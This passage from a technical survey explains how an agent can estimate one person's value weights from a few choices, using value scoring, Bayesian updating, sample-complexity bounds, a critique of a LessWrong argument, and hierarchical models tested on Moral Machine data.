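This doesn't make the models better judges of what a text means to a particular person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text annotation in general, found that language models agree more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders, and that a majority vote among models agrees more with individual people than the average single model does. So part of the disagreement is individual variation, which voting reduces. For values, *Value Alignment of Social Media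 Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared labels for 4,503 social media posts with the consensus of several annotators. The language model's typical error was 1.45 points, while a single annotator's was 1.74.

A language model can thus stand in for an average reader, but the agent works for one person. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,079 people 30 posts each from real feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and asked which of the 19 values each post expressed. One post was a reminder that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw a concern for other people and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed a good deal about humility. Across the whole collection, people agreed little with each other, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with individuals even less.

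Epstein and colleagues then trained a language model on the labels and adjusted it to each person with a few of that person's labels. Measured by rank correlation, its predictions matched a person's labels 66% better than other people's labels did, and 28% better than the consensus did. Some of the disagreement about values must therefore be consistent within each person, because the model could not have learned from random disagreement.

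### Comparisons on a single value

A scorer can also learn from people who compare two options with respect to fairness alone, leaving aside everything else that matters about them. The first stage of the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns a grounding for each value from comparisons of this kind. Each comparison records how much better one option does, as a number y between 0 and 1:

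y = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the two options' scores on the value. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the logistic choice model, but here it stands for a measured degree and not for the chance of an answer. If people put reporting ahead of silence on fairness with a y of 0.73, the difference in fairness scores is +1.

The size of the difference matters because a weighted sum trades one amount against another. If people say only that reporting is fairer and silence is more loyal, the agent can't tell which difference is larger. When graded comparisons aren't available, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate both options on a scale and computing y from the ratings.

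A neural network then learns scores that reproduce the comparisons as closely as possible. The researchers prove that, for the options compared, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, provided the network can represent the true scores and the comparisons link all the options, directly or through others. The constant does not matter because it cancels out when the agent subtracts one option's score from the other's.

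In the second stage, the agent keeps the scores fixed and estimates the weights that explain a person's behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights and predicts how someone with those weights would act. It then compares how often each action occurs in the predicted and real behaviour, adjusts the weights to bring the two closer, and repeats. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

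Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The network learned its scores from 10,000 graded comparisons between sequences of actions. When the researchers replaced the true scores with the learned ones, over 98% of preferences between random pairs of sequences stayed the same. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the second stage estimated 0.201 and 0.800. Small errors in the scores therefore barely affected the weights, at least when the agent had plenty of data.

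The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The network learned almost perfect scores from 7,000 comparisons, yet some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
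| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can lead to the same routes, even when the scores are perfect.

Both simulations made the task easier than it would be with real people. The comparisons came straight from the true scores, without human error. The second stage used each simulated agent's complete decision rule, whereas a real learner would see only a sample of its behaviour. Collecting thousands of comparisons is practical only if many people share the result. A group can make the comparisons once, and each new person then answers only the questions about weights.

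Software that learns the scores and weights together from people's choices could change what "fairness" measures to fit those choices, although this approach would take less work. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) propose a design that gives priority to experts' comparisons on each value and fits people's choices only after that. Everyone again shares one grounding, but a person's weights can change with the context, for instance between a business trip and a holiday. They had not yet tested the design, and they left groundings that differ between people for later work.

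### Similarity to cases that already have scores

An agent can score a new case by comparing it with cases that people have already scored. It needs a kernel, which is a function that gives the similarity of any two cases. The predicted score of the new case is

ŷ = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the known scores, k* lists the new case's similarity to each scored case, and K is the table of similarities among the scored cases. Cases similar to the new one count for more, and the inverse of K keeps near-duplicates from counting twice.

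For example, suppose people have scored two actions from the set used by Wynn and colleagues on fairness. Giving first place to a girl who stole her costume design has a score of −0.8, and demanding an A for handing in one paper has a score of −0.4. (The numbers are invented.) Staying silent about the friend who cheated has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them, and they have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. The formula then gives

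0.6 × (−0.8 − 0.4) / (1 + 0.2) = −0.6

If the agent puts the new case's similarity to each of the two old cases at 0.3 instead of 0.6, its prediction changes to −0.3. If it makes an equally large mistake about the similarity between the two old cases, 0.5 instead of 0.2, the prediction is −0.48, which is closer to the right answer. Wynn and colleagues also derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the error grows as the agent's similarity judgments move away from people's, and that mistakes about how new cases relate to old ones increase it most.

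Their experiment is an earlier result, and most of its models are now old. They used 20 language and embedding models to measure how similar the 50 actions were to each other, and compared the results with similarity ratings from 200 people. A learning agent then used each model's similarities in turn. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25 and received people's average rating of that action, with noise added. Afterward, it chose among 25 new actions without further feedback.

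Models whose similarities were closer to people's led to better choices among the new actions, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for loyalty and 0.35 for fairness. The correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.57 when the researchers counted only the similarities between old and new actions, as expected from their argument. In a control experiment, they gave the agent similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. The new actions it chose then had an average fairness rating of 51, compared with 85 when it used people's similarities. It chose an action rated below 50 about 430 times in 1,000, compared with about 3 times in 1,000 with people's similarities.

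The method's weakness is that overall similarity can miss the one feature that matters. Passing an exam by copying and passing it by studying are alike in most respects, but not in fairness. Better similarities also didn't help with new actions when the quality was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect is because difficulty depends on the person. Fairness could have the same problem if people mean different things by it. A thousand rounds of feedback is also far more than one person will give, so the method suits a grounding that many people share. In the same study, language models given the past actions and their ratings in the prompt made very few immoral choices, with most models averaging fewer than one, so an agent with a capable language model has less need of a kernel.

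### Which dimensions matter in a case

Most values on a long list are irrelevant to any given case, but an automatic scorer can still make small errors on them. Suppose that only two of Schwartz's 19 values matter when a friend has cheated, and that the scorer makes independent random errors of about 0.3 on each of the other 17. If the person gives each of those 17 a weight of 1, the errors together typically change the advantage of reporting the friend by 0.3 × √17, or about 1.2. A full point of fairness at the same weight would change it by only 1. The agent can avoid these errors by first deciding which dimensions are relevant and treating the rest as ties.

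In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use relevance to tailor a language model's advice. They surveyed 959 people in the United States with the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and computed each person's score on the 19 values relative to that person's own average. From these they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, and a language model rated each value's relevance to each scenario as 0, 0.5 or 1. For each scenario, the method multiplies each value's relevance by the person's score on that value and keeps the two values with the highest results.

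For someone asking about the friend who cheated, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | Person's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Universalism | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conformity | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Achievement is this person's strongest value but is left out of the prompt. The prompt instructs the language model to favour benevolence and universalism, and to give less priority to conformity, which is relevant to the situation but has a negative score.

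Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with a prompt that described the person's whole profile. A second language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The rank correlation between these ratings and the person's scores was 0.372 with the selected values, 0.292 with the full profile and 0.131 with no information about the person. The best method, which also trained the model to express particular values, reached 0.522. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation was 0.354 with the selected values and 0.214 with the full profile.

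The comparison supports picking out the relevant values, but some of the gain came from the instruction naming values to play down, since the match got worse when the researchers removed it. The correlation also covered only the values that the relevance ratings had picked out, so it could not show whether those ratings had missed a relevant value. When people rated a sample of the replies, their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the language model's. They rated the selected values only slightly higher in the tailored replies (4.62 out of 6) than in ordinary ones (4.44).

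The study is weaker evidence about learning from a few answers, because each profile took 57 questionnaire items and the aim was to make advice reflect a person's values, not to predict the person's choices. Relevance also doesn't show which option serves each value, so a predictor would still need that information. Keeping just two values suited the techniques for steering the model, but a third value can decide a close case. Someone with a negative score on a value may still care about it.

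### How scoring errors change the weights

Random errors make a value look less important than it is. Take the fairness-first candidate, whose weight on fairness is 2, and a large number of questions in which the options differ by one point on fairness and tie on loyalty. This candidate chooses the fairer option 88% of the time. Now suppose the scorer marks the wrong option as fairer in one question out of five, at random. The candidate then chooses the option marked as fairer in

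0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

of the questions. Under the logistic choice model, 73% means an advantage of 1, so the agent estimates the weight at about 1, half its true value. More answers won't correct this. If the scorer makes no mistakes about loyalty, the person also seems to care only twice as much about fairness as about loyalty, when the true ratio is four to one. If it makes as many mistakes about loyalty, both weights shrink and the ratio comes out at about 3.3.

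When errors vary in size, linear regression gives a good approximation of how much the weight shrinks. The weight is multiplied by the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the errors vary as much as the true scores, the weight is roughly halved.

A bias that the scorer applies to every case has a different effect. If it adds the same amount to both options, it disappears from the difference and does no harm. But suppose the scorer treats disloyalty as somewhat unfair, and adds 0.4 to an option's fairness score for every point of loyalty. Reporting the friend then gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on fairness. Since the fairness scores now include some credit for loyalty, the agent corrects for it by lowering its estimate of the loyalty weight by 0.4 times the fairness weight. After many varied questions, it arrives at these estimates:

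| Candidate | True weights (fairness, loyalty) | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first | 2, 0.5 | 2, −0.3 |
| Even | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| Loyalty-first | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 1.8 |

The bias in the fairness scores causes errors in the loyalty weights, and the fairness-first candidate even seems to dislike loyalty. The agent's predictions are still correct. For that candidate, reporting has an estimated advantage of 2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, the same as the true 2 − 0.5. But the wrong weights mislead a person who reads them, and they make predictions wrong if a developer replaces the scorer and keeps them. With an unbiased scorer, the same weights give reporting an advantage of 2.3, and the predicted chance that this candidate reports the friend rises from 82% to 91%. A developer who switches to a new language model for scoring should therefore estimate everyone's weights again.

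### Whose idea of fairness the scorer uses

A scorer's idea of fairness comes from the people who supplied its ratings or comparisons or, if the scorer is a language model, from its training and the definition in the prompt. The person answering may mean something else by fairness, like the one mentioned earlier who won't report the friend because the penalty itself seems unfair. Suppose this person's weights are 2 on fairness and 0.5 on loyalty, and they see reporting as a −0.5 on fairness. Reporting then has an advantage of 2 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = −1.5, and they will stay silent 82% of the time. If the agent keeps the fairness score at +1 and knows the loyalty weight, it can explain this only with a fairness weight of −1, so it would conclude that the person is against fairness when they care a great deal about it.

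The agent could learn a personal grounding from a few of each user's own labels, as Epstein and colleagues did, but it would have to ask more questions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge a related limit of their method, which uses the same relevance ratings for everyone even though a scenario may raise different values for different people.

It is often simpler to split fairness into equality and proportionality, so that people who mean different things by the word can share both scoring functions. The split doesn't help with the person who objects to the penalty, because neither function accounts for it. In that case the agent would learn more by asking the person which option they think is fairer, and why, than by asking them to make another choice.

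## Computing one person's weights from a few answers

Once the agent has scores for a question, each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less. The agent starts with a prior, its probabilities over the possible weights before it has seen any answers, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, its probabilities afterwards. It multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given the answer, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

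### Two answers about cheating

In the question about the friend who cheated, reporting has an advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the fairness-first candidate, −1.5 for the loyalty-first candidate and 0 for the even one. The logistic choice model turns these advantages into chances of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.50 of answering "report". The agent has no reason to favour any candidate, so it gives each a prior probability of one third.

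Suppose the person answers "report". The agent multiplies each prior by the matching chance, which gives 0.27, 0.06 and 0.17. These add up to 0.50, and dividing each product by 0.50 gives the posterior. The agent then asks about a flatmate who lied to get a grant, a case with the same scores, and the person again answers "report". The agent repeats the calculation, using the first posterior as the prior.

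| | Fairness-first | Loyalty-first | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering "report" | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one "report" | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| After two | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

If the second answer had been "stay silent", the probabilities would have been 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46. One answer each way is evidence for the even candidate, regardless of order.

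To predict the next answer, the agent averages the three candidates' chances of reporting, weighted by each candidate's current probability. The predicted chance that the person will report in another case like these rises from 50% to 63% after one answer and to 71% after two. It can't exceed 82%, however often the person reports, because that is the fairness-first candidate's chance of reporting, and no one in the pool cares more about fairness.

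### Logistic regression with a normal prior

In practice the agent lets each weight take any value. A common choice is a normal prior, a bell curve for each weight with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The most probable weights after a set of answers are those that maximise

Σᵢ log P(answer i given w) − Σⱼ (wⱼ − mⱼ)² / (2s²)

The first sum is larger when the weights fit the answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior means. Statisticians call this regularised logistic regression, and standard software solves it almost instantly for a short list of dimensions. At the solution,

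w = m + s² Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the list of the chosen option's scores minus the rejected option's, and pᵢ is the probability of the person's actual answer under the fitted weights. Each answer moves the weights towards the chosen option's scores, and the effect is larger when pᵢ is low.

If the priors for fairness and loyalty both have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the two "report" answers raise fairness and lower loyalty by the same amount t, where t = 2/(1 + exp(2t)). Solving this gives t of about 0.52, so the weights are 1.77 for fairness and 0.73 for loyalty. The averages over the three candidates are very close to these, at 1.75 and 0.75.

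The spread of the posterior also has an approximate formula. Its covariance matrix, which holds the uncertainty about each weight and how the uncertainties go together, is roughly the inverse of

I/s² + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the fairness weight minus the loyalty weight started at 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and now stands at 1.04 with a standard deviation of 1.06. That still leaves roughly a one in six chance that loyalty matters more to this person than fairness.

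### Fewer answers than dimensions

The answers change the weights only along the score differences between the options in the questions asked. If the list also includes care, and reporting and silence score the same on care in both cases, the care weight keeps its prior mean and uncertainty.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. One of the paper's comparison models estimated each person's weights on 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, from only that person's first eight answers. Eight answers can inform at most eight independent combinations of the 18 weights, so the prior alone determines at least ten other combinations.

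The prior mean therefore matters. With a mean of zero, the agent assumes that the person is indifferent to a value until their answers show otherwise, so it starts by giving two options equal probability if they differ only in care. For values that nearly everyone holds, a typical person's weights are a better prior mean, and the agent can estimate them from other people's answers.

A very wide prior isn't neutral either. If each weight has a standard deviation of 10, the advantage of reporting has a prior standard deviation of about 14. Before asking anything, the agent would then assume that in about nine out of ten cases like this, the person has at least an 88% chance of answering one particular way.

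Without a prior, the estimated weights can grow without limit. The chance of two "report" answers is 0.67 if the advantage of reporting is 1.5, 0.91 if it is 3, and 0.9999 if it is 10. A larger advantage always fits these answers better, so there is no best estimate. The software stops at an arbitrary large number or fails to converge, and the agent becomes almost certain about the person after only two answers.

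The same thing happens whenever some set of weights favours the chosen option in every answer, because multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit. Such weights always exist if the questions are independent of one another and no more numerous than the dimensions. They are also common with more questions. Even if a person tossed a coin to answer each of ten varied questions on five dimensions, there would be a 50% chance that some weights fitted all ten answers. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) avoids the problem by capping the overall size of the weights. A normal prior also avoids it, by penalising weights more as they grow instead of setting a fixed limit.

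### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The agent should use the whole posterior, because keeping only the most probable weights can lead to a different choice. Suppose that after the two "report" answers, reporting in a new case means handing over a friend's private messages, so it scores +1 on fairness and −3 on loyalty. Under the fairness-first weights, which are the most probable, reporting has an advantage of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Its advantage is −2.5 under the even weights and −5.5 under the loyalty-first weights. The average, weighted by probability, is about −0.5, so the agent should stay silent even though the most probable weights favor reporting.

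Average weights would have led to the same decision, since 1.75 − 3 × 0.75 is also −0.5. They are enough for ranking options, but the agent can't use them to calculate how likely it is to be wrong. Here there is a 70% chance that staying silent is a mistake that loses 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.35. A question that removed this uncertainty would be worth asking if the time and annoyance it caused the person amounted to less than 0.35. The agent also needs the spread of the weights to update on the next answer, because the same answer should move an uncertain estimate further than a firm one.

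### How people infer each other's preferences

People face the same problem when they decide whom to trust. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) tested whether they solve it in a similar way. In its Utility Bayesian Model, an observer holds probabilities over another person's weights and updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice. The model uses the logistic choice rule with a temperature.

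In the first experiment, 83 people watched four artificial agents choose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player. Each agent had fixed weights on its own points and the other player's: (1, 1) for a utilitarian, (1, 0) for a selfish agent, (1, −1) for a competitive one and (−1, 0) for a masochist. Different agents often made the same choice, so one observation rarely identified the agent. After watching a choice, participants predicted the same agent's next choice, which usually involved different amounts, and didn't find out whether they were right.

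The researchers scored each model by how improbable it made the participants' predictions, so a lower loss is better.

| Model of the observer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best model with a few fixed types | about 8,470 |
| Prior beliefs, no learning | 10,684 |
| Last observed choice only | 12,058 |
| Random | 13,272 |

The comparison with types is directly relevant to the three candidates used here. Stanley and colleagues placed 25 evenly spaced points on the plane of possible weights. They tested every set of three or four points, and a sample of larger sets, as the only types an observer recognises. This produced more than 15,000 models, and they fitted the prior probabilities of the types in each one. Three ready-made typologies, including one that divides people into good and evil, did worse than the random model, but this is weaker evidence because their priors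 were not fitted to the participants.

The full model did about as well with 25 points as with 441, so covering the whole range of weights seems to matter more than dividing it finely. An agent that recognises only three types assigns zero probability to anyone in between, whatever their answers. But the experiment studied how people predict others, and it used only two weights and artificial agents that never contradicted themselves. It doesn't show that a continuous model predicts real people's moral choices better.

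In a second experiment, 73 students played similar games with one another, and the researchers compared how well 526 utility functions described their choices and predictions. The functions differed in whether they included terms for altruism, envy (a dislike of being behind) and guilt (a dislike of being ahead), and in whether the effect of a payoff grew in proportion to its size. The top-ranked function had seven parameters: weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and three exponents that make the effect of the payoffs nonlinear. A plain weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, which is the closest match to the personal value function, ranked 273rd.

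The ranking deserves some caution because it depends on how parameters are counted. Stanley and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a function for each parameter. Their published scores count the seven parameters only once, although each participant had a separate set. If every participant's parameters were counted at the same penalty per parameter, the top-ranked function's penalty would be about 3,200 points larger than that of the best two-parameter function. Its fit is better by only about 800 points, so the two-parameter function would rank first.

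The larger function is also harder to estimate. The researchers simulated people with known parameters, gave each 60 random choices, and tried to recover the parameters from those choices. The average correlation between true and recovered values was 0.97 for the best one-parameter function and 0.89 for the best two-parameter function, but 0.63 with seven parameters and 0.44 with nine. Within the seven-parameter function, they recovered the weights more accurately (0.60 to 0.86) than the exponents (0.37 to 0.67). With twenty answers, an agent should prefer a simple function even if a more complicated one describes people better.

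### How many comparisons are enough

Yao and colleagues show how the error depends on the number of dimensions and answers when the agent does not choose the comparisons. If the options differ on d dimensions and the person answers n questions, the squared error in the predicted advantages is on the order of d/n, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Twice as many dimensions require twice as many answers for the same error, and halving the error requires four times as many answers.

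When the person typically picks the better option about 73% of the time, the formula for the posterior's spread implies a typical error of about √(5d/n) for d dimensions and n answers, once n is well above d. With five dimensions and 100 answers, the error is about 0.5, so if the agent predicts a 73% chance, the true chance could easily be 62% or 82%. With 400 answers, the error falls to 0.25. With only 20, it would be 1.1, which is larger than many of the advantages the agent is trying to predict. A good prior then contributes as much as the answers do.

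The agent needs fewer answers if only a few dimensions matter to the person, even if it doesn't know which. Yao and colleagues prove that when k of the d weights differ from zero, the squared error is on the order of k·log(d/k)/n. For someone who cares about two of Schwartz's 19 values, k·log(d/k) is about 4.5, which replaces the factor d = 19. To reach this rate, the agent has to fit every possible pair of values and keep the best, which is easy with 171 pairs but infeasible with thousands of dimensions. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights works nearly as well if the questions meet some conditions.

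Choosing the questions well can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the agent wants to know how many points of fairness would make up for one point of loyalty. This ratio is 0.25 for the fairness-first candidate, 1 for the even one and 4 for the loyalty-first one, so the agent searches between 0 and 8. If the person never errs, each question can halve the remaining range, and six answers narrow it to 0.125. Questions at random points in the range would need about 130 answers to narrow it as much. With five dimensions there are four such ratios to find, so about 24 answers to well-chosen questions are enough. The number of answers needed grows as d·log(1/ε) for well-chosen questions and d/ε for random ones, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the error the agent will accept.

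Real answers contain errors, and a person who is nearly indifferent answers almost at random. One early wrong answer would permanently send a simple halving search into the wrong half, whereas Bayes' rule keeps some probability on both halves. Choosing questions carefully still saves answers when there are errors, but the squared error can't fall faster than 1/n unless the agent can make the differences between the options larger. Both kinds of question therefore need on the order of d/ε² answers. Ge and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses its questions can learn the weights themselves efficiently, with or without errors in the answers.

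A person's consistency can affect the accuracy of the inference more than the prior does. In another simulation by Stanley and colleagues, observers inferred someone's altruism from 24 choices. The correlation between inferred and true altruism was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic, while changing the width of the prior changed the correlation by at most 0.07.

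For five dimensions, a consistent person's answers to about 25 well-chosen questions should give usable weights. If the questions are random, about 100 are needed. Answers to 20 random questions mostly show which values the person ranks highest.

### Does value learning need few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, argues that whether human values can be learned depends on how many dimensions they have. It proposes that evolution limited human motivation to a small number of channels, and that values are learnable only because of this. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the claim but not in the numbers.

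The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent watches an expert perform a task and tries to do as well by the expert's own standards, which are an unknown weighted sum of k features. The theorem covers m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Here ε is how much worse than the expert the agent may do, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 to about a hundred. The post sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, and concludes that complex values would take at least 20 billion samples. The first two rows below are the results with those settings.

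| Demonstrations in the bound | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Loss of 10% of the largest possible total | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| The same, limiting the error on each feature | 1,200 | 2,100 |

Abbeel and Ng prove that these numbers of demonstrations suffice. The post calls them necessary, but the theorem doesn't rule out that far fewer would do, and their experiments suggest that far fewer would. In a simulated grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, a few demonstrations brought the agent close to the expert's performance, while the formula gives about a billion for ε = 0.1. In a driving simulator with 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate each of five driving styles, as judged by eye.

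If 1.2 million demonstrations were necessary, even values with ten dimensions would be impossible to learn, because nobody can give that many.

The post also mistakenly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, because ε is an absolute loss on a total that can reach 1/(1 − γ). That maximum is 10 or 100 with these settings, so the tolerance is 1% or 0.1%. The third row of the table uses a 10% tolerance, and the numbers no longer depend on γ.

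Most of the gap between 10 and 1,000 dimensions comes from one step in the proof. Abbeel and Ng first limit the error on each feature separately, which adds only the logarithm. They then convert this into a limit on the combined distance over all the features, which adds the factor k. But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the loss can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. The conversion is therefore unnecessary for an agent that matches the expert feature by feature. The last row leaves out the conversion, and the ratio between 1,000 and 10 dimensions falls from 177 to less than 2.

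The theorem is also about performing as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng point out that their method may never recover the expert's actual weights, so the bound doesn't establish how hard it is to learn them.

The general direction of the argument is better supported for comparisons. The d/n result of Yao and colleagues includes a lower bound, so a person with 1,000 weights that all matter would have to answer about a hundred times as many questions as a person with ten, or 20,000 compared with 200 by the rough rule above. One person won't give 20,000 answers, but that is still a million times fewer than 20 billion.

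The post suggests testing whether values have about ten dimensions by checking whether predictions stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. That result would only weakly support the idea, because predictions also level off when the remaining errors come from the person's own inconsistency. Also, an error proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of comparisons, shrinks gradually and doesn't level off abruptly at any point.

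In the comments, one reader offered further evidence that values have few dimensions. Language models trained to write bad code can start behaving badly in general, and a few directions in the model's internal numbers often control this. Another reader replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number, because the direction works only if the model already knows what an elephant is. In a further reply, a commenter granted that each dimension could take a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. A separate objection was that people's values also come from a lifetime of detailed experience, so even a simple inborn reward system could produce complicated values.

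The elephant objection corresponds to the difference between weights and grounding. A person might have only five weights, which the agent can estimate from 25 good answers, but the grounding behind them takes a long, complicated description. A few answers from one person are enough only because the agent gets the grounding from elsewhere.

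## Using other people's answers to need fewer from this person

The agent can also get its prior from elsewhere. So far each of the three candidates has started at one third, because the agent knew nothing about who was likely to be answering. If it has already questioned many other students, it knows roughly how common each kind of person is. Suppose 80% of them are loyalty-first, 10% even and 10% fairness-first, and the agent uses these shares as its prior for a new student. If the new student is also loyalty-first, their true chance of staying silent about the friend who cheated is 82%, and the agent's predictions approach it like this:

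| "Stay silent" answers so far | Predicted chance of silence, equal prior | Predicted chance of silence, prior from other students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 72% |
| 1 | 63% | 78% |
| 2 | 71% | 80% |
| 4 | 78% | 81% |

One answer with the better prior is worth as much as four with the equal one.

### A group mean and a group covariance

A hierarchical model does the same for weights that can take any value. It treats the weights of person i as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution for the whole group:

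wᵢ ~ Normal(μ, C)

Here μ lists the group's average weights, and the covariance matrix C describes how much each weight varies across people and how the weights vary together. The agent estimates μ, C and each person's weights at the same time, so each answer informs the estimates of μ and C as well as the weights of the person who gave it.

The more people in the group differ, the more the agent relies on a person's own answers. Suppose estimating one option's advantage over another from these answers alone gives a typical error of e, and true advantages vary across the group with a standard deviation of s. The best estimate then gives the person's own answers a share of s²/(s² + e²) and the group mean the rest. By the rough rule given earlier, e is about 1.1 after 20 random questions on five dimensions. In a group of similar people (s = 0.5), the person's own answers get a share of 17%,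 and the error falls to 0.46. In a diverse group (s = 2), they get 77%, and the error falls only to 0.96. Other people's answers therefore save many questions when people are similar, which is also when personal weights matter least.

Correlations between weights let one answer inform several of them. The formula for the most probable weights becomes

w = μ + C Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the person's answers, as before. Take average weights of 1.25 on fairness and loyalty and a standard deviation of 1 for every weight. Suppose that people who care more about fairness also tend to care more about care, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the other correlations are zero. One "report" answer raises the fairness weight by 0.34 and lowers the loyalty weight by 0.34. It also raises the care weight by 0.17, although reporting and silence tie on care.

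Knowing one weight can replace questions about another only if the two are strongly correlated. Even if the agent knew the fairness weight exactly, a correlation of 0.5 between the two weights would reduce the standard deviation of the care weight only from 1 to 0.87, while a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.44. A correlation of 0.21, like the one between questionnaire scores for equality and proportionality, would leave it at 0.98.

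### The Moral Machine test

Kim and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this approach in 2018, using dilemmas about driverless cars from the Moral Machine website. Each dilemma offers two outcomes that save different people or animals. The dilemmas draw on 20 kinds of character and vary whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a red light. The researchers list these characters and circumstances as 24 entries and use a table of zeros and ones to convert them into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for instance, counts once as female and once as a doctor, and an outcome that saves three old people scores 3 on "old". This table is the grounding, and it is unusually easy to write because the dilemmas use predefined characters.

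The group distribution covers the 18 feature weights. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, so a choice that favours an infant should also raise the estimated weight on pregnancy. To illustrate the model, they fitted it to 1,287 answers from 99 people from Denmark and estimated the group's average weights, the covariances and each person's own weights.

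For the main test they selected 10,000 people who had each judged at least 13 dilemmas. They drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from this pool, fitted the models to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. Three simpler models served as benchmarks:

| Model | What the weights apply to | Separate weights for each person | Learns from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
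| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | No | One set of weights for all |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | No | One set of weights for all |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | 18 features | Yes | Yes |

The gap between the first two benchmarks measures the gain from replacing characters with features. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's gap with benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its gap with benchmark 3 to the group's answers. The hierarchical model and benchmarks 1 and 2 predicted better as the group grew. Benchmark 3 didn't improve, because other people's answers don't affect its estimates.

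The last two gaps are harder to interpret than the first. Only the hierarchical model learns correlations between weights, so its lead over benchmark 3 reflects both the group average and the correlations. The "group" was only a random sample of visitors to a website, and the test answers concerned the same kind of dilemma as the training answers. Kim and colleagues list predictions in other moral settings as a next step.

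Kim and colleagues found that how long people took to answer was also informative. The 1,727 participants, all in the United States, answered more slowly when the fitted model predicted a chance near 50% for either choice. A quick answer therefore suggests that the person strongly preferred the option they chose, and an agent that took this into account could learn more from each question. The researchers proposed such an agent but had not built it.

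### Learning the dimensions from the group as well

The Moral Machine comes with predefined features, but most text doesn't. Low-rank reward models learn both the dimensions and the weights from many people's choices. They model each person's preferences as a different mixture of a few base functions, each of which can score any text. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a huge table of users and items from the few known entries.

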